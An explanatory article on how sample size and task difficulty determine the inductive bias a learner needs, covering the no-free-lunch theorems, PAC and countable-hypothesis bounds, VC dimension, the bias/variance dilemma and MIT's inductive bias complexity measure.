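# How sample size and problem difficulty determine the inductive bias a learner needs

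## What is inductive bias, and why does learning need it?

In machine learning, a program derives a rule from examples rather than following one that a person wrote. Examples alone never determine which rule is right, because many rules agree on every example and disagree elsewhere. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning program end up with one of those rules and not another. A common claim is that the need for inductive bias grows as examples get scarcer and the problem gets harder. On this view, a program can learn an easy task from a million examples with weak assumptions, but needs strong assumptions to learn a difficult task from fifty.

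Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, argued early on that both limited data and difficult problems create a need for inductive bias. Methods that assume almost nothing about the form of the answer approach the best possible performance on any task as the number of examples grows without limit. At realistic sample sizes, their results depend too much on the particular examples at hand, and for a task like reading every legible handwritten character, the researchers thought a large enough collection existed only in theory. If the number of examples stays fixed while the boundary between two classes gets wavier, a general-purpose method also breaks down unless someone builds in the expectation of a repeating wave. Geman and colleagues concluded that learning complex tasks is "essentially impossible without the a priori introduction of carefully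 ...". A later paper, *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, quantifies the inductive bias a task requires as the information a learner needs to do well minus the information its data provide.

### The basic terms

A training set is a collection of examples, each an input paired with its correct output. The sample size, n, is the number of distinct examples in it. A hypothesis is a function that assigns an output to every possible input, and the hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses under consideration. A learner takes a training set and returns one hypothesis.

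Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, evaluate a learned hypothesis by two numbers, the share of training examples it gets wrong and the probability that it gets a fresh example from the same source wrong. Generalization is success on fresh examples. A learner overfits when it fits features peculiar to its training examples, which makes its error on fresh ones higher than necessary. It underfits when its hypothesis space contains no good hypothesis, so even its training error stays high.

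The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of bias in 1980. He counted as bias any ground for choosing one generalization over another, apart from agreement with the training examples. The definition is deliberately broad. It takes in an assumption that a designer wrote down and equally a tendency that nobody intended. (Statisticians also use "bias" for a systematic error in an estimate. An inductive bias can cause such an error, but it need not.)

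### The smallest example

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the need for bias with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A hypothesis labels each kind tasty or not tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 hypotheses. Suppose someone has tasted five kinds. The table gives their labels and three rules that match all five.

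| Bowl | Verdict | Rule A: tasty if hot | Rule B: tasty if hot and dull | Rule C: tasty if hot, or if bright and reeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold, dull, not reeking | no | no | no | no |
| cold, dull, reeking | no | no | no | no |
| cold, bright, not reeking | no | no | no | no |
| hot, dull, not reeking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| hot, dull, reeking | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| cold, bright, reeking | untasted | no | no | yes |
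| hot, bright, not reeking | untasted | yes | no | yes |
| hot, bright, reeking | untasted | yes | no | yes |

Each verdict halves the number of remaining hypotheses, from 256 to 128 and so on down to 8. Those eight cover every way of labelling the three untasted kinds, so each untasted kind is tasty under four of them and not tasty under the other four. Whatever a learner guesses for the three kinds, it gets all three right under one hypothesis, two right under three, one right under three, and none right under one. Averaged over the eight hypotheses, half its guesses are wrong. A sixth bowl would leave four hypotheses, split just as evenly on each of the last two kinds. Most people would bet on rule A, and they may well be right, but the five verdicts fit rule B equally well.

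*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains that the same counting works at any size. With N possible inputs, k possible outputs and n distinct examples, exactly k^(N−n) functions fit the examples. For any input outside the examples, k^(N−n−1) of these functions give each possible output. Each output therefore has a 1/k share of these functions, however large n becomes, until the examples include that input.

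An inductive bias must suit the task as well as narrow the hypothesis space. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 18. The learner sees three examples, in which the inputs 4, 8 and 11 return themselves. The rule "output equals input" fits all three, and so does the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, but the cubic sends 0 to 9 instead of 0. The first rule belongs to the family of straight lines, and the second to the family of cubics that share its two leading terms. Each family has 361 members, so they are equally restrictive, but each is useless if the true rule lies in the other.

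Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, ran the oatmeal problem as an experiment with seven binary inputs. That gives 128 rows and about 3 × 10³⁸ functions. They trained on 64 rows, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, roughly 2 × 10¹⁹, that fit perfectly. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the other 64 rows. Neural networks did far better when the true function was simple, in the sense of having a short description. (A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes.)

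Mingard and colleagues also weakened their networks' tendency toward simple functions by widening the spread of the random starting weights, and error on simple targets rose significantly. They estimated that the weakened networks still produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. Even this bias was too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of description, so the networks still mostly produced complicated ones. When the true function was itself very complicated, the stronger bias toward simplicity stopped helping, and both kinds of network did badly.

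### No free lunch, and the reply

The general result behind these examples is called "no free lunch". Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared any two learners by their error on inputs outside the training set. Loosely speaking, each learner beats the other on equally many possible targets. This holds even between cross-validation, which chooses the method that does best on held-out examples, and a rule that chooses the method that does worst. Averaged uniformly over every possible target, each learner that must answer yes or no is wrong half the time on those inputs.

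The weak point of this result is the uniform average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the main criticism, that a uniform average describes a world in which past examples give no information about new ones, so it is no surprise that all learners perform equally well there. Wolpert replied that the burden of proof is on whoever thinks the real world is different. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that he never justified the uniform average either. They keep a weaker statement that needs no average: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. This is enough to make bias unavoidable, but it doesn't imply that all biases are equally good.

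Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, use measurements to argue against the uniform average. Almost every labeling drawn at random from all possible labelings is incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the list of labels can reproduce it, but real labels compress well. The team used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets and of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard datasets of small photographs, and rejected, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that those labels came from a uniform draw. They also rearranged tables, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still did well, although their design was poorly suited to the data.

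Goldblum and colleagues argue that, in principle, the choice of model need not depend on the amount of training data, contrary to conventional wisdom. A single learner that can represent almost anything, but leans toward simple functions, could work for both small and large samples.

I would not say that this refutes Wolpert, and it does not have to.

None of this refutes Wolpert's theorem, which concerns what logic alone can guarantee. Goldblum and colleagues rely on a fact about the world, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that past experience cannot supply a bias without a prior assumption. The same counting argument applies if we treat each past problem as one example and the next problem as the unseen input. A preference for simplicity is also an assumption. Sterkenburg and colleagues complain that people often appeal to "simplicity" where they lack a theorem, because no proof connects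 the simplicity of an individual hypothesis with its success on new data. The argument for this assumption is its good record so far.

### Where bias enters a neural network

In a neural network the bias has no single location. It comes in at five places:

- Architecture, the layout of the network's connections, settles which functions the network can compute at all and which ones random weights produce often.
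- The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step to reduce training error, settles which of many equally good solutions a training run reaches.
- Regularization is any change to training that favours simpler or more stable solutions, such as weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights toward zero.
- Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, such as a mirrored photograph with its label unchanged, so that the network learns from data that mirroring makes no difference.
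- Earlier training on other data, or pretraining, gives the network starting weights that already reflect regularities found elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about how much the optimizer contributes. Goldblum and colleagues mostly credit the architecture, pointing out that networks can generalize well without the random sampling used in ordinary training, and even without following gradients (the local slope of the error). Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue in effect that accuracy on new examples of the same task is too narrow a test. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task, one after another. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimizer forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with two more common optimizers, and stored what they had learned more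 compactly. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) makes a similar point about financial time series, where the signal is faint. Optimizers there can reach statistically indistinguishable test errors and still select different functions. Both sides may be right, since a bias can strongly affect which function a network learns while barely changing its score on a particular test.

Goldblum and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generate short sequences, first with random weights and then with its pretrained ones. Even with random weights, it produced simple sequences much more often than uniform sampling would, and with pretrained weights it produced them more often still.

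### Hard constraints and soft biases

An inductive bias can be a hard constraint, which rules out some functions altogether, or a soft bias, which ranks functions without ruling any out. The usual example of a hard constraint is the convolutional network, which is designed for images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes how to turn a fully connected network into a convolutional one by deleting the connections between distant parts of the image and making the remaining ones use the same weights at every position. The result is equivariant to shifts, which means that moving an object in the image moves the network's response by the same amount. Real networks fall slightly short of this because of how they sample the image. A soft version of this bias keeps all the connections and adds a penalty that grows as the weights depart from the convolutional pattern.

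If a hard constraint excludes the true function, no number of examples will lead the learner to it. Geman and colleagues therefore asked that a designed bias be "harmless", meaning that the hypothesis space still contains the true function or something close to it. With a soft bias, enough data can override a wrong assumption.

Wilson compared three models on three simple curve-fitting problems: a polynomial of degree 2, a polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. The penalized model matched or beat the better of the other two at every sample size on all three problems. These are toy problems with one input variable, but they suggest a different reading of the claim. The penalty did not have to become stronger as the sample shrank, because the same penalty largely determined the fit when there were few examples, and the data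 did when there were many. Wilson uses the same idea to explain why very large networks can generalize.

Aapo Hyvärinen, a computer scientist at the University of Helsinki, argues that a good inductive bias is necessary only because data are limited. With infinite data, one could learn the right bias by testing candidate models on examples held back from training. He is clearly right in the oatmeal case, since anyone who has tasted all eight kinds needs no assumptions. But a dataset of photographs covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 colour values, so about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different images are possible, and the dataset contains 60,000.

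Testing candidate models, however, takes far less than infinite data. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone used 20,000 held-out examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's error on new data would, with more than 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. This doesn't guarantee that any of the 100 million models is good, so someone still has to pick a set of candidates that includes a good one.

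## How do bias and training examples trade against each other in theory?

Suppose a rule looks at 3 of 100 binary inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of those 3 are 1. This rule is a parity. A learner that knows this much, but not which 3 inputs matter, has 161,700 candidate rules, the number of ways to choose 3 inputs from 100. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 161,700 ≈ 17.3 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers.

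Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all possible inputs, so a random example with a correct label eliminates each wrong candidate with probability 1/2. After 17 examples, an average of about 1.2 wrong candidates remain. After 22, the chance that any remain is below 5%.

If an expert tells the learner that the 3 inputs lie among 10 named ones, 120 candidates (6.9 bits) remain, and 12 examples give the same confidence as 22 did without the hint. The hint supplies 10.4 bits and replaces ten examples.

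If the hint is wrong, all 120 candidates are wrong, and 12 examples have about a 97% chance of eliminating them all. A learner that can drop the hint then goes back to the full list, reuses the same examples and needs about ten more examples, while a learner with the hint built in as a hard constraint never finds the rule.

A harder problem requires more examples or a stronger inductive bias. A parity of 10 inputs out of 100 has about 1.7 × 10¹³ candidates, so identifying the right one takes 44 bits. The learner therefore needs 49 examples instead of the 22 it needed for the easier problem, or a correspondingly better hint. The calculation assumes that the labels contain no mistakes and that the learner can check every candidate. Neural networks trained on parities can need far more examples than this calculation gives.

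### When nearly right is good enough

Most rules are harder to tell apart than parities. Two rules that disagree on one input in a thousand will usually agree on all of a few hundred examples, but mistaking one for the other causes few errors. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which accounts for both facts. The learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis whose error on fresh examples is at most ε.

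David Haussler's *Overview of the Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) Learning Framework* gives the number of examples that is enough for any learner whose hypothesis fits all its training data. The argument is short. A hypothesis with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and so with n of them with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one fits all the data is below |H| × e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

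n = (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln 1/δ)

For the parity of 3 inputs, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 150 examples without the expert's hint and 78 with it. Each bit of uncertainty adds ln 2/ε examples, which is about 7 here and 69 at 1% error. These figures are higher than the direct count because the formula allows for wrong candidates that err on only about a tenth of inputs, while a wrong parity errs on half.

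### Weighing hypotheses instead of counting them

Counting treats all hypotheses alike, and the formula above also requires a perfect fit to the training data. Wilson uses a result that drops both restrictions, the countable-hypothesis bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every hypothesis h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n )

- R(h) is the error rate of h on fresh examples.
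- R̂(h) is its error rate on the training examples.
- P(h) is the prior weight of h, a number that someone assigns to it before seeing the data. The weights of all hypotheses together add up to at most 1.
- δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails.
- n is the sample size.

For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the chance that its training error understates its true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). The bound covers all hypotheses at once by dividing the accepted risk δ among them in proportion to their prior weights, so that h gets the share δ × P(h). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives the square root in the bound.

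Solved for n, with g for the largest acceptable gap between the two error rates, the bound becomes

n = (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2g²

For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a function with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ needs about 3,600 examples, and one with prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ needs about 34,800. Each halving of the prior weight adds about 35 examples.

With a fixed sample, one can instead solve for the smallest prior weight the sample can support. If a function that takes b bits to describe has weight 2⁻ᵇ, that minimum weight sets the maximum description length, in bits.

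| Sample size | Bits supported at a gap of 0.1 | Bits supported at a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | none |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 284 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 2,881 | 717 |
| 1,000,000 | 28,849 | 7,209 |

With 100 examples, the bound cannot guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 even for a single function chosen in advance, because that takes 150 examples. With a million examples, the bound guarantees this for a function that fits into about 3.6 kilobytes, roughly two pages of plain text.

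The bias enters this bound through the prior P(h). The prior's total weight is fixed, so giving more weight to some functions means giving less to others. Concentrating the weight helps only if it falls on functions that fit the data. In the example above, the bound requires about 31,200 fewer examples with the better-placed prior, however each prior spreads the rest of its weight.

The bound also shows why a soft bias can require few extra examples. A learner that isn't sure the parity involves only 3 inputs can give half the prior weight to the 161,700 parities of 3 inputs and the other half to the remaining parities, of which there are about 10³⁰. If the parity does involve only 3 inputs, the bound is just one bit, or 35 examples, higher than if the learner had put all the weight on those parities.

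Wilson explains that the bound can be applied to a real network trained by any method. One measures the network's training error, compresses the network, and uses the size of the compressed file as the number of bits. The guarantee holds even if the prior doesn't match the training procedure's inductive bias, though a badly chosen prior weakens it. Wilson cites a refined calculation of this kind that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 photographs for a network with millions of weights.

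All this concerns what is sufficient. The bound gives 750 examples for the parity of 3 inputs, and direct counting showed that 22 will do. A function with a tiny prior weight may still predict perfectly after a handful of examples; the bound just offers no assurance of it. It therefore can't prove that a small sample *requires* a strong bias. (Measuring how many bits a real task needs is a separate problem.)

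### What no learner can do without

The usual lower bound on the number of examples a learner needs relies on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the hypotheses in a space can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "the size lies between a and b" can label any two sizes in all four ways, but they can't label three sizes in every way, because no interval contains the smallest and the largest but leaves out the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2.

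Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that if the set of possible target rules has VC dimension V, every learner needs at least (V − 1)/(32ε) examples. The bound holds for V ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, regardless of the learner's computing power or the hypotheses it uses.

The proof builds a difficult source of examples from V inputs that the possible rules can label in every way. One input appears with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other V − 1 split the remaining 8ε equally. A learner with only (V − 1)/32ε examples will usually see fewer than half of these rare inputs. For each one it hasn't seen, the rules that fit its data are evenly split between the two labels, so it will get half of the unseen inputs wrong on average. Those inputs have a total probability of more than 4ε, which makes its expected error at least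 2ε.

Conjunctions over 100 binary inputs illustrate the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed. A rule may require each input to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰⁰ rules, and their VC dimension is at least 100. For an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the PAC formula shows that 1,145 examples are enough, and the lower bound shows that at least 31 are necessary. The gap is wide, but both numbers grow in proportion to the number of inputs and to 1/ε, so Ehrenfeucht and colleagues could call the result tight up to a constant factor.

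The lower bound proves part of the claim. If a "harder" problem means a richer set of rules that the learner cannot exclude in advance, then harder problems need more examples, and the learner can reduce that minimum only by knowing more beforehand. But the bound applies to the worst-case distribution of examples and the worst-case target rule in the set, so a given task may need far fewer examples.

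Because the theory allows for every target and every source, the curve it predicts lies above every learning curve that anyone could plot. Haussler concluded in his overview that "the basic PAC theory is not good for predicting learning curves". The results above also assume that training and test examples are independent draws from the same source, so they give no guarantee for a learner trained on one hospital's scans and tested on another's.

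Limited computing time sometimes pushes designers toward a weaker bias. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues discuss rules made of k alternatives, each a conjunction. With unlimited time, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of inputs, but as far as anyone knows, finding a rule of exactly this form is computationally intractable. The best fast method they knew of searches a larger space, where fitting rules are easier to find, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of inputs to the power k. For 3 alternatives and 100 inputs, that is a million examples against a hundred, ignoring constant factors.

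### Haussler's measure of bias

Haussler measured the strength of a learner's bias by the VC dimension of its "effective hypothesis space", which contains the hypotheses the learner might return for a given kind of target and sample size. A lower VC dimension means a stronger bias. He proposed this measure in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning* (1986) and developed it at full length in *Quantifying Inductive Bias* (1988).

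The choice of the effective space matters because a learner may be able to represent many rules but return only a few. Haussler's main example was a conjunction with few conditions hidden among many irrelevant attributes. If a learner returns the most specific conjunction that fits the examples, its guarantee requires a number of examples that grows at least linearly with the number of attributes. If it prefers the conjunction with the fewest conditions, that number grows only logarithmically.

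For yes/no attributes, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the PAC formula gives 1,145 examples for a learner that considers all conjunctions of 100 attributes, and about 11,000 for 1,000 attributes. A learner that considers only conjunctions of up to three conditions needs 187 and about 256, respectively. So a strong bias helps most when there are many irrelevant attributes, provided that the true rule is short. Finding the shortest conjunction that fits the examples is intractable in general, so Haussler used a step-by-step method that returns a slightly longer one and needs only slightly more examples.

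This part of the theory has held up well. A preference for short rules is effectively a soft bias, and the 1986 paper already quantified its value in training examples. The VC dimension has held up less well as a measure because, as Wilson points out, it depends on every hypothesis in a space, so adding unlikely ones raises it. In the parity example, adding all the other parities raises the VC dimension from at most 17 to 100, while the countable-hypothesis bound rises by 35 examples.

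### Ten examples per weight

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied the same theory to neural networks whose units output one of two values. They showed that the VC dimension of such a network is at most a little larger than its number of weights, W. If a network with N units gets all but a fraction ε/2 of its training examples right, it will almost certainly get all but a fraction ε of new ones right, provided that the sample size is at least

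n = (32W/ε) × ln(32N/ε)

They also proved that for networks with one hidden layer (one layer of units between input and output), a learner with fewer than roughly W/ε examples will fail on some sources.

For a network with 10,000 weights and 100 units, and a target error of 10%, the formula gives about 33 million examples. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was an overestimate. They dropped it and the logarithm to get a rule of thumb of W/ε examples, or ten per weight for 90% accuracy, which they thought worked fairly well in practice. On their account, a small sample calls for a small network.

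The theorems still hold, but the rule of thumb has failed. The CIFAR-10 network in Wilson's example has millions of weights, so the rule would require tens of millions of images, but the dataset contains 60,000. The rule fails because it treats the number of weights as a measure of how complicated the learned function is. Baum and Haussler came close to this point when they proved that if training leaves most weights at zero, the required sample depends mainly on the remaining weights, even if nobody knows in advance which ones will remain.

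### The bias/variance dilemma

Geman and colleagues approached the question from statistics. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and looking at its predictions for one input. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

average squared error = (average prediction − right answer)² + average of (prediction − average prediction)²

The first term is the squared bias, in the statistician's sense of a systematic error, and the second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular sample. If the right answer is 10 and two samples lead to predictions of 11 and 15, the average prediction is 13. The squared bias is 9, the variance is 4, and they add up to the average squared error of 13. (When labels are noisy, the "right answer" is the average label for that input.)

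General-purpose methods do poorly at realistic sample sizes because their variance is high, which Geman and colleagues regarded as a consequence of their low bias. They wrote that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train."

One experiment used an artificial problem in which a wavy line separates two classes, with 100 training examples and 100 repetitions. When the labels were exact, the best neural network was the largest, with 15 hidden units, but when the labels near the line were blurred, the best had only one. A method that averages the labels of the nearest training examples worked best with two or three neighbours on exact labels and eight or nine on blurred ones. Since the sample size never changed, this is direct evidence that noise, one kind of difficulty, can favour a stronger bias.

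Their experiment with handwritten digits examined how well the bias fit the task. The nearest-neighbour method needs a measure of the distance between two images. Counting the pixels that differed gave about the same error as a neural network. They then measured how much one digit must be stretched or bent to match another, where shifting a digit adds nothing to the distance. With the same number of examples, the error fell significantly. Results like these supported their conclusion that complex tasks call for designed biases. They wrote that important properties "must be built-in or 'hard-wired'", perhaps with some later tuning.

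The split of error into bias and variance is an algebraic identity, but whether lowering one raises the other is an empirical question, and for neural networks the trade-off has turned out to be avoidable. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, found that bias and variance both fell as they made networks wider. They divided the variance into one part due to the choice of training sample and another due to the random starting weights. Once the networks were large enough, extra width left the sampling part roughly unchanged and reduced the part due to the starting weights. They accept that the trade-off holds in many other cases.

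Brady Neal's *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) argues that even the 1992 neural network experiments by Geman and colleagues do not support the claim that variance rises with the number of hidden units. The digit experiment certainly counts against the claim, because variance dipped in the largest networks, though Geman and colleagues attributed the dip to incomplete training and their decision to stop early. But they did report a rise on the wavy-line problem, so I would call the 1992 evidence mixed.

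Geman and colleagues' conclusion that structure must be built in depended on flexible networks always having high variance, which would force a designer with a small sample to restrict them by hand. But variance can fall as networks grow, so some of the necessary bias must come from the network and its training without anyone designing it, as the preference for simple functions in Mingard and colleagues' experiments suggests. Some of the structure can also come from data. Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, image networks without the built-in shift rule of convolutional ones, can end up even more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks after training. Geman and colleagues were right that a learner with limited data needs a bias that suits its task, which the digit experiment still illustrates well, but they were wrong to infer that people would have to build that bias in.

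## Can the amount of bias that a task needs be measured?

In the countable-hypothesis bound, someone first chooses a prior, and the bound then gives a number of examples that is enough. The question can also run the other way: with the training set fixed, how many bits must a bias supply before a learner generalizes? François Chollet proposed in 2019 to define the difficulty of a task in roughly these terms, and Akhilan Boopathy, Ila Fiete and colleagues at MIT turned the idea into a formula in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*. They define the inductive bias complexity of a task as

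Ĩ = −log₂ P(generalizes | fits the training data)

The probability is taken over hypotheses drawn at random from a very broad space in which all are equally likely. A hypothesis "fits" if it makes no errors on the training examples, and "generalizes" if its error on new examples is at most ε.

In the oatmeal example, eight rules fit the five verdicts, and only one of them is right about all three untasted kinds. The probability of choosing that rule at random is 1/8, so the measure is 3 bits. A sixth verdict lowers it to 2 bits. If one mistake in three is acceptable, four of the eight rules qualify, and the measure is 1 bit.

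### From a probability to a formula

Nobody can list the functions that classify photographs, so the MIT team replaced the count with a volume. They treat each class as a sphere of its own, with the inputs spread evenly over its surface. The surface has m dimensions, where m is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways in which the inputs really vary. (The surface of a globe has m = 2.)

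One can write a smooth function on a sphere as a sum of waves, much as one can split a sound into pure tones. The hypothesis space contains every function whose waves stay below a frequency cutoff. The team sets the cutoff by the smallest distance between two inputs of different classes, since a classifier needs no finer detail than that. If K is the highest frequency level below the cutoff, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, each sphere has

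E = C(m + K − 1, m) + C(m + K, m)

waves. A classifier for d classes has d outputs, each output needs its own coefficients on each of the d spheres, and each coefficient has two parts. That makes 2d²E adjustable numbers. A training example fixes the d outputs at one point and so removes d of these free dimensions, which leaves 2d²E − nd after n examples.

With two classes and K = 3, a task of intrinsic dimension 2 has 16 waves and 128 adjustable numbers. Ten examples remove 20 of these, leaving 108 free dimensions. At intrinsic dimension 6 there are 112 waves and 896 adjustable numbers, and ten examples leave 876 free dimensions. Removing every free dimension would take 64 examples at dimension 2 and 448 at dimension 6.

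The remaining step is to estimate what share of the fitting functions generalizes. The team proved that a fitting function is sure to generalize if its coefficients lie close enough to those of the true function. The allowed distance grows with the target error, and it shrinks as fresh inputs lie farther from the training examples. They then approximated the fitting functions as a many-dimensional disk and the safe ones as a smaller disk inside it. With D free dimensions, a disk of half the radius holds only 2⁻ᴰ of the volume, so the measure is the number of free dimensions times the logarithm of the ratio of the radii:

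Ĩ ≈ (2d²E − nd) × (log b + (3/2) log d + log K − (1/m) log n − log(ε/L) + log c)

Here b is the largest output a function can have, L is how sensitive the loss is to changes in the output, and c depends only on m and d. With b = 1 and ε/L = 0.1, the example comes to about 680 bits at intrinsic dimension 2 and about 6,000 bits at dimension 6.

The formula gives an upper bound and relies on several approximations. Functions outside the smaller disk may generalize too, and the formula covers only learners that fit their training data perfectly. The team says it aimed to capture trends rather than precise numbers.

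### The trends and the estimates

The measure falls roughly linearly with sample size. Ten more examples take the 680 bits down to about 510. It rises only logarithmically as the target error shrinks, because halving the target adds one bit per free dimension. With intrinsic dimension it rises exponentially, at least while K is large compared with m. (At K = 3 the growth soon slows.)

The team estimated the intrinsic dimension of several standard benchmarks from the distances between neighbouring images, and then applied the formula.

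| Task | Intrinsic dimension | Inductive bias complexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 14 | about 10¹⁶ |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 19 | about 10³¹ |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 27 | about 3 × 10³² |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 48 | about 10⁴¹ |
| One-shot Omniglot | far higher | about 10¹⁴⁵ |

Omniglot is a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In the one-shot task, a learner sees one image of each of 20 characters and then classifies a new image. The formula treats the whole set of 20 images as one input and the resulting classifier as the output, so the dimensions of the 20 images add up. As a result, the task's measured difficulty is far higher than ImageNet's, even though its images are simple pen strokes.

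Combining two tasks has a similar effect. Classifying one MNIST digit takes about 10¹⁶ bits of bias, but classifying both digits in an unrelated pair takes at least 10²⁶. A learner that expects the input to consist of two unrelated parts can treat the pair as two easy problems, so this expectation supplies nearly all the extra bits. The team suggests that neural networks may supply so much bias by breaking inputs into parts of lower dimension.

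For real image collections, the linear effect of sample size nearly disappears. ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs remove about 10⁹ of roughly 10⁴⁰ free dimensions. Sample size matters almost only through the term (1/m) log n, and doubling the number of photographs lowers the measure by less than a tenth of one percent. The team calculated that a learner without strong bias would need about 10¹⁵³ photographs, and that even these would only about halve the measure. Their explanation is that, without strong constraints, an example gives information only about its immediate neighbourhood.

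### Where the size of the numbers comes from

The code that defines and trains a modern image classifier takes up well under a megabyte, or less than 10⁷ bits, so its designers cannot have written down 10⁴¹ bits of bias. The number is so large because it is measured from a uniform prior over every function below the cutoff, and a sensible learner would never consider nearly all of those functions. Under a prior that favours short programs, the same classifier would need far fewer bits. The team acknowledges this and says that building some of the constraints of real networks into the hypothesis space could lower the numbers.

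The estimate is also very sensitive to the cutoff, which depends on the closest pair of images from different classes. A few unusually similar images can therefore change the estimate substantially.

Two of the team's own checks are more damaging. In one, they replaced every ImageNet label with zero. In the other, they replaced the true labelling with a function drawn at random from the hypothesis space. Both tasks came out at 3.55 × 10⁴¹ bits, the same as the real ImageNet. (If the cutoff follows the recipe, the all-zero task needs no detail and comes out at 0 bits.) The three figures match because a uniform prior gives a structured function no more weight than one with no structure. But a learner that merely prefers simple functions has most of the bias it needs for the all-zero task and almost none of what it needs for the random one, and experiments by Mingard and colleagues showed how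 much that difference matters to real networks.

*Position* (2025), a paper about how fragile many measures of generalization are, sensibly requires anyone who proposes such a measure to report how it changes with the complexity of the data and with sample size. Inductive bias complexity barely changes with sample size on ImageNet, and once the hypothesis space is fixed, it does not depend on the complexity of the target.

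### The bias of a particular model

The team also compared architectures by substituting each model's published test error for the target error ε in the formula and calculating the number of bits.

| Model | CIFAR-10 (× 10³² bits) | ImageNet (× 10⁴¹ bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 2.250 | 2.063 |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 2.709 | 2.290 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 3.195 | 2.362 |
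| BiT-L (convolutional) | 3.453 | 2.449 |
| ViT-H/14 (vision transformer) | 3.513 | 2.461 |

Within a column, only the test error changes from row to row, so each entry is the model's test error on a stretched logarithmic scale. It can't explain why one model has a lower error than another. The scale is also odd, because a linear classifier that mislabels nearly every ImageNet photograph receives 84% as many bits as the transformer.

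The vision transformer supplies the most bias by this measure, although the team points out that it is arguably less constrained than the convolutional networks. Both can be true because, on the team's definition, a model supplies much bias if it ends up with functions that generalize on the task, however many other functions it could represent. Haussler's measure, the VC dimension of the effective hypothesis space, counts restriction instead and can rank the same models in the opposite order. The claim that small samples need stronger bias could therefore be true in one sense of "stronger" and false in the other. If "stronger" means "better suited to the task", the claim is close to a tautology.

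Another difficulty is identifying where the bias comes from. BiT-L and ViT-H/14 were both pretrained on a private Google collection of about 300 million images. The table counts everything they learned from those images as part of the architecture's bias, although the formula is supposed to hold the training data fixed.

### Sampling instead of bounding

In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) addressed the problem of the hidden prior by defining the required bias as −log₂ of the probability that a hypothesis from a stated distribution reaches the target error. If that distribution consists of networks already trained on the data, the measure gives the information still missing after training. The measure depends explicitly on the starting distribution, so the same task has a different value for each one.

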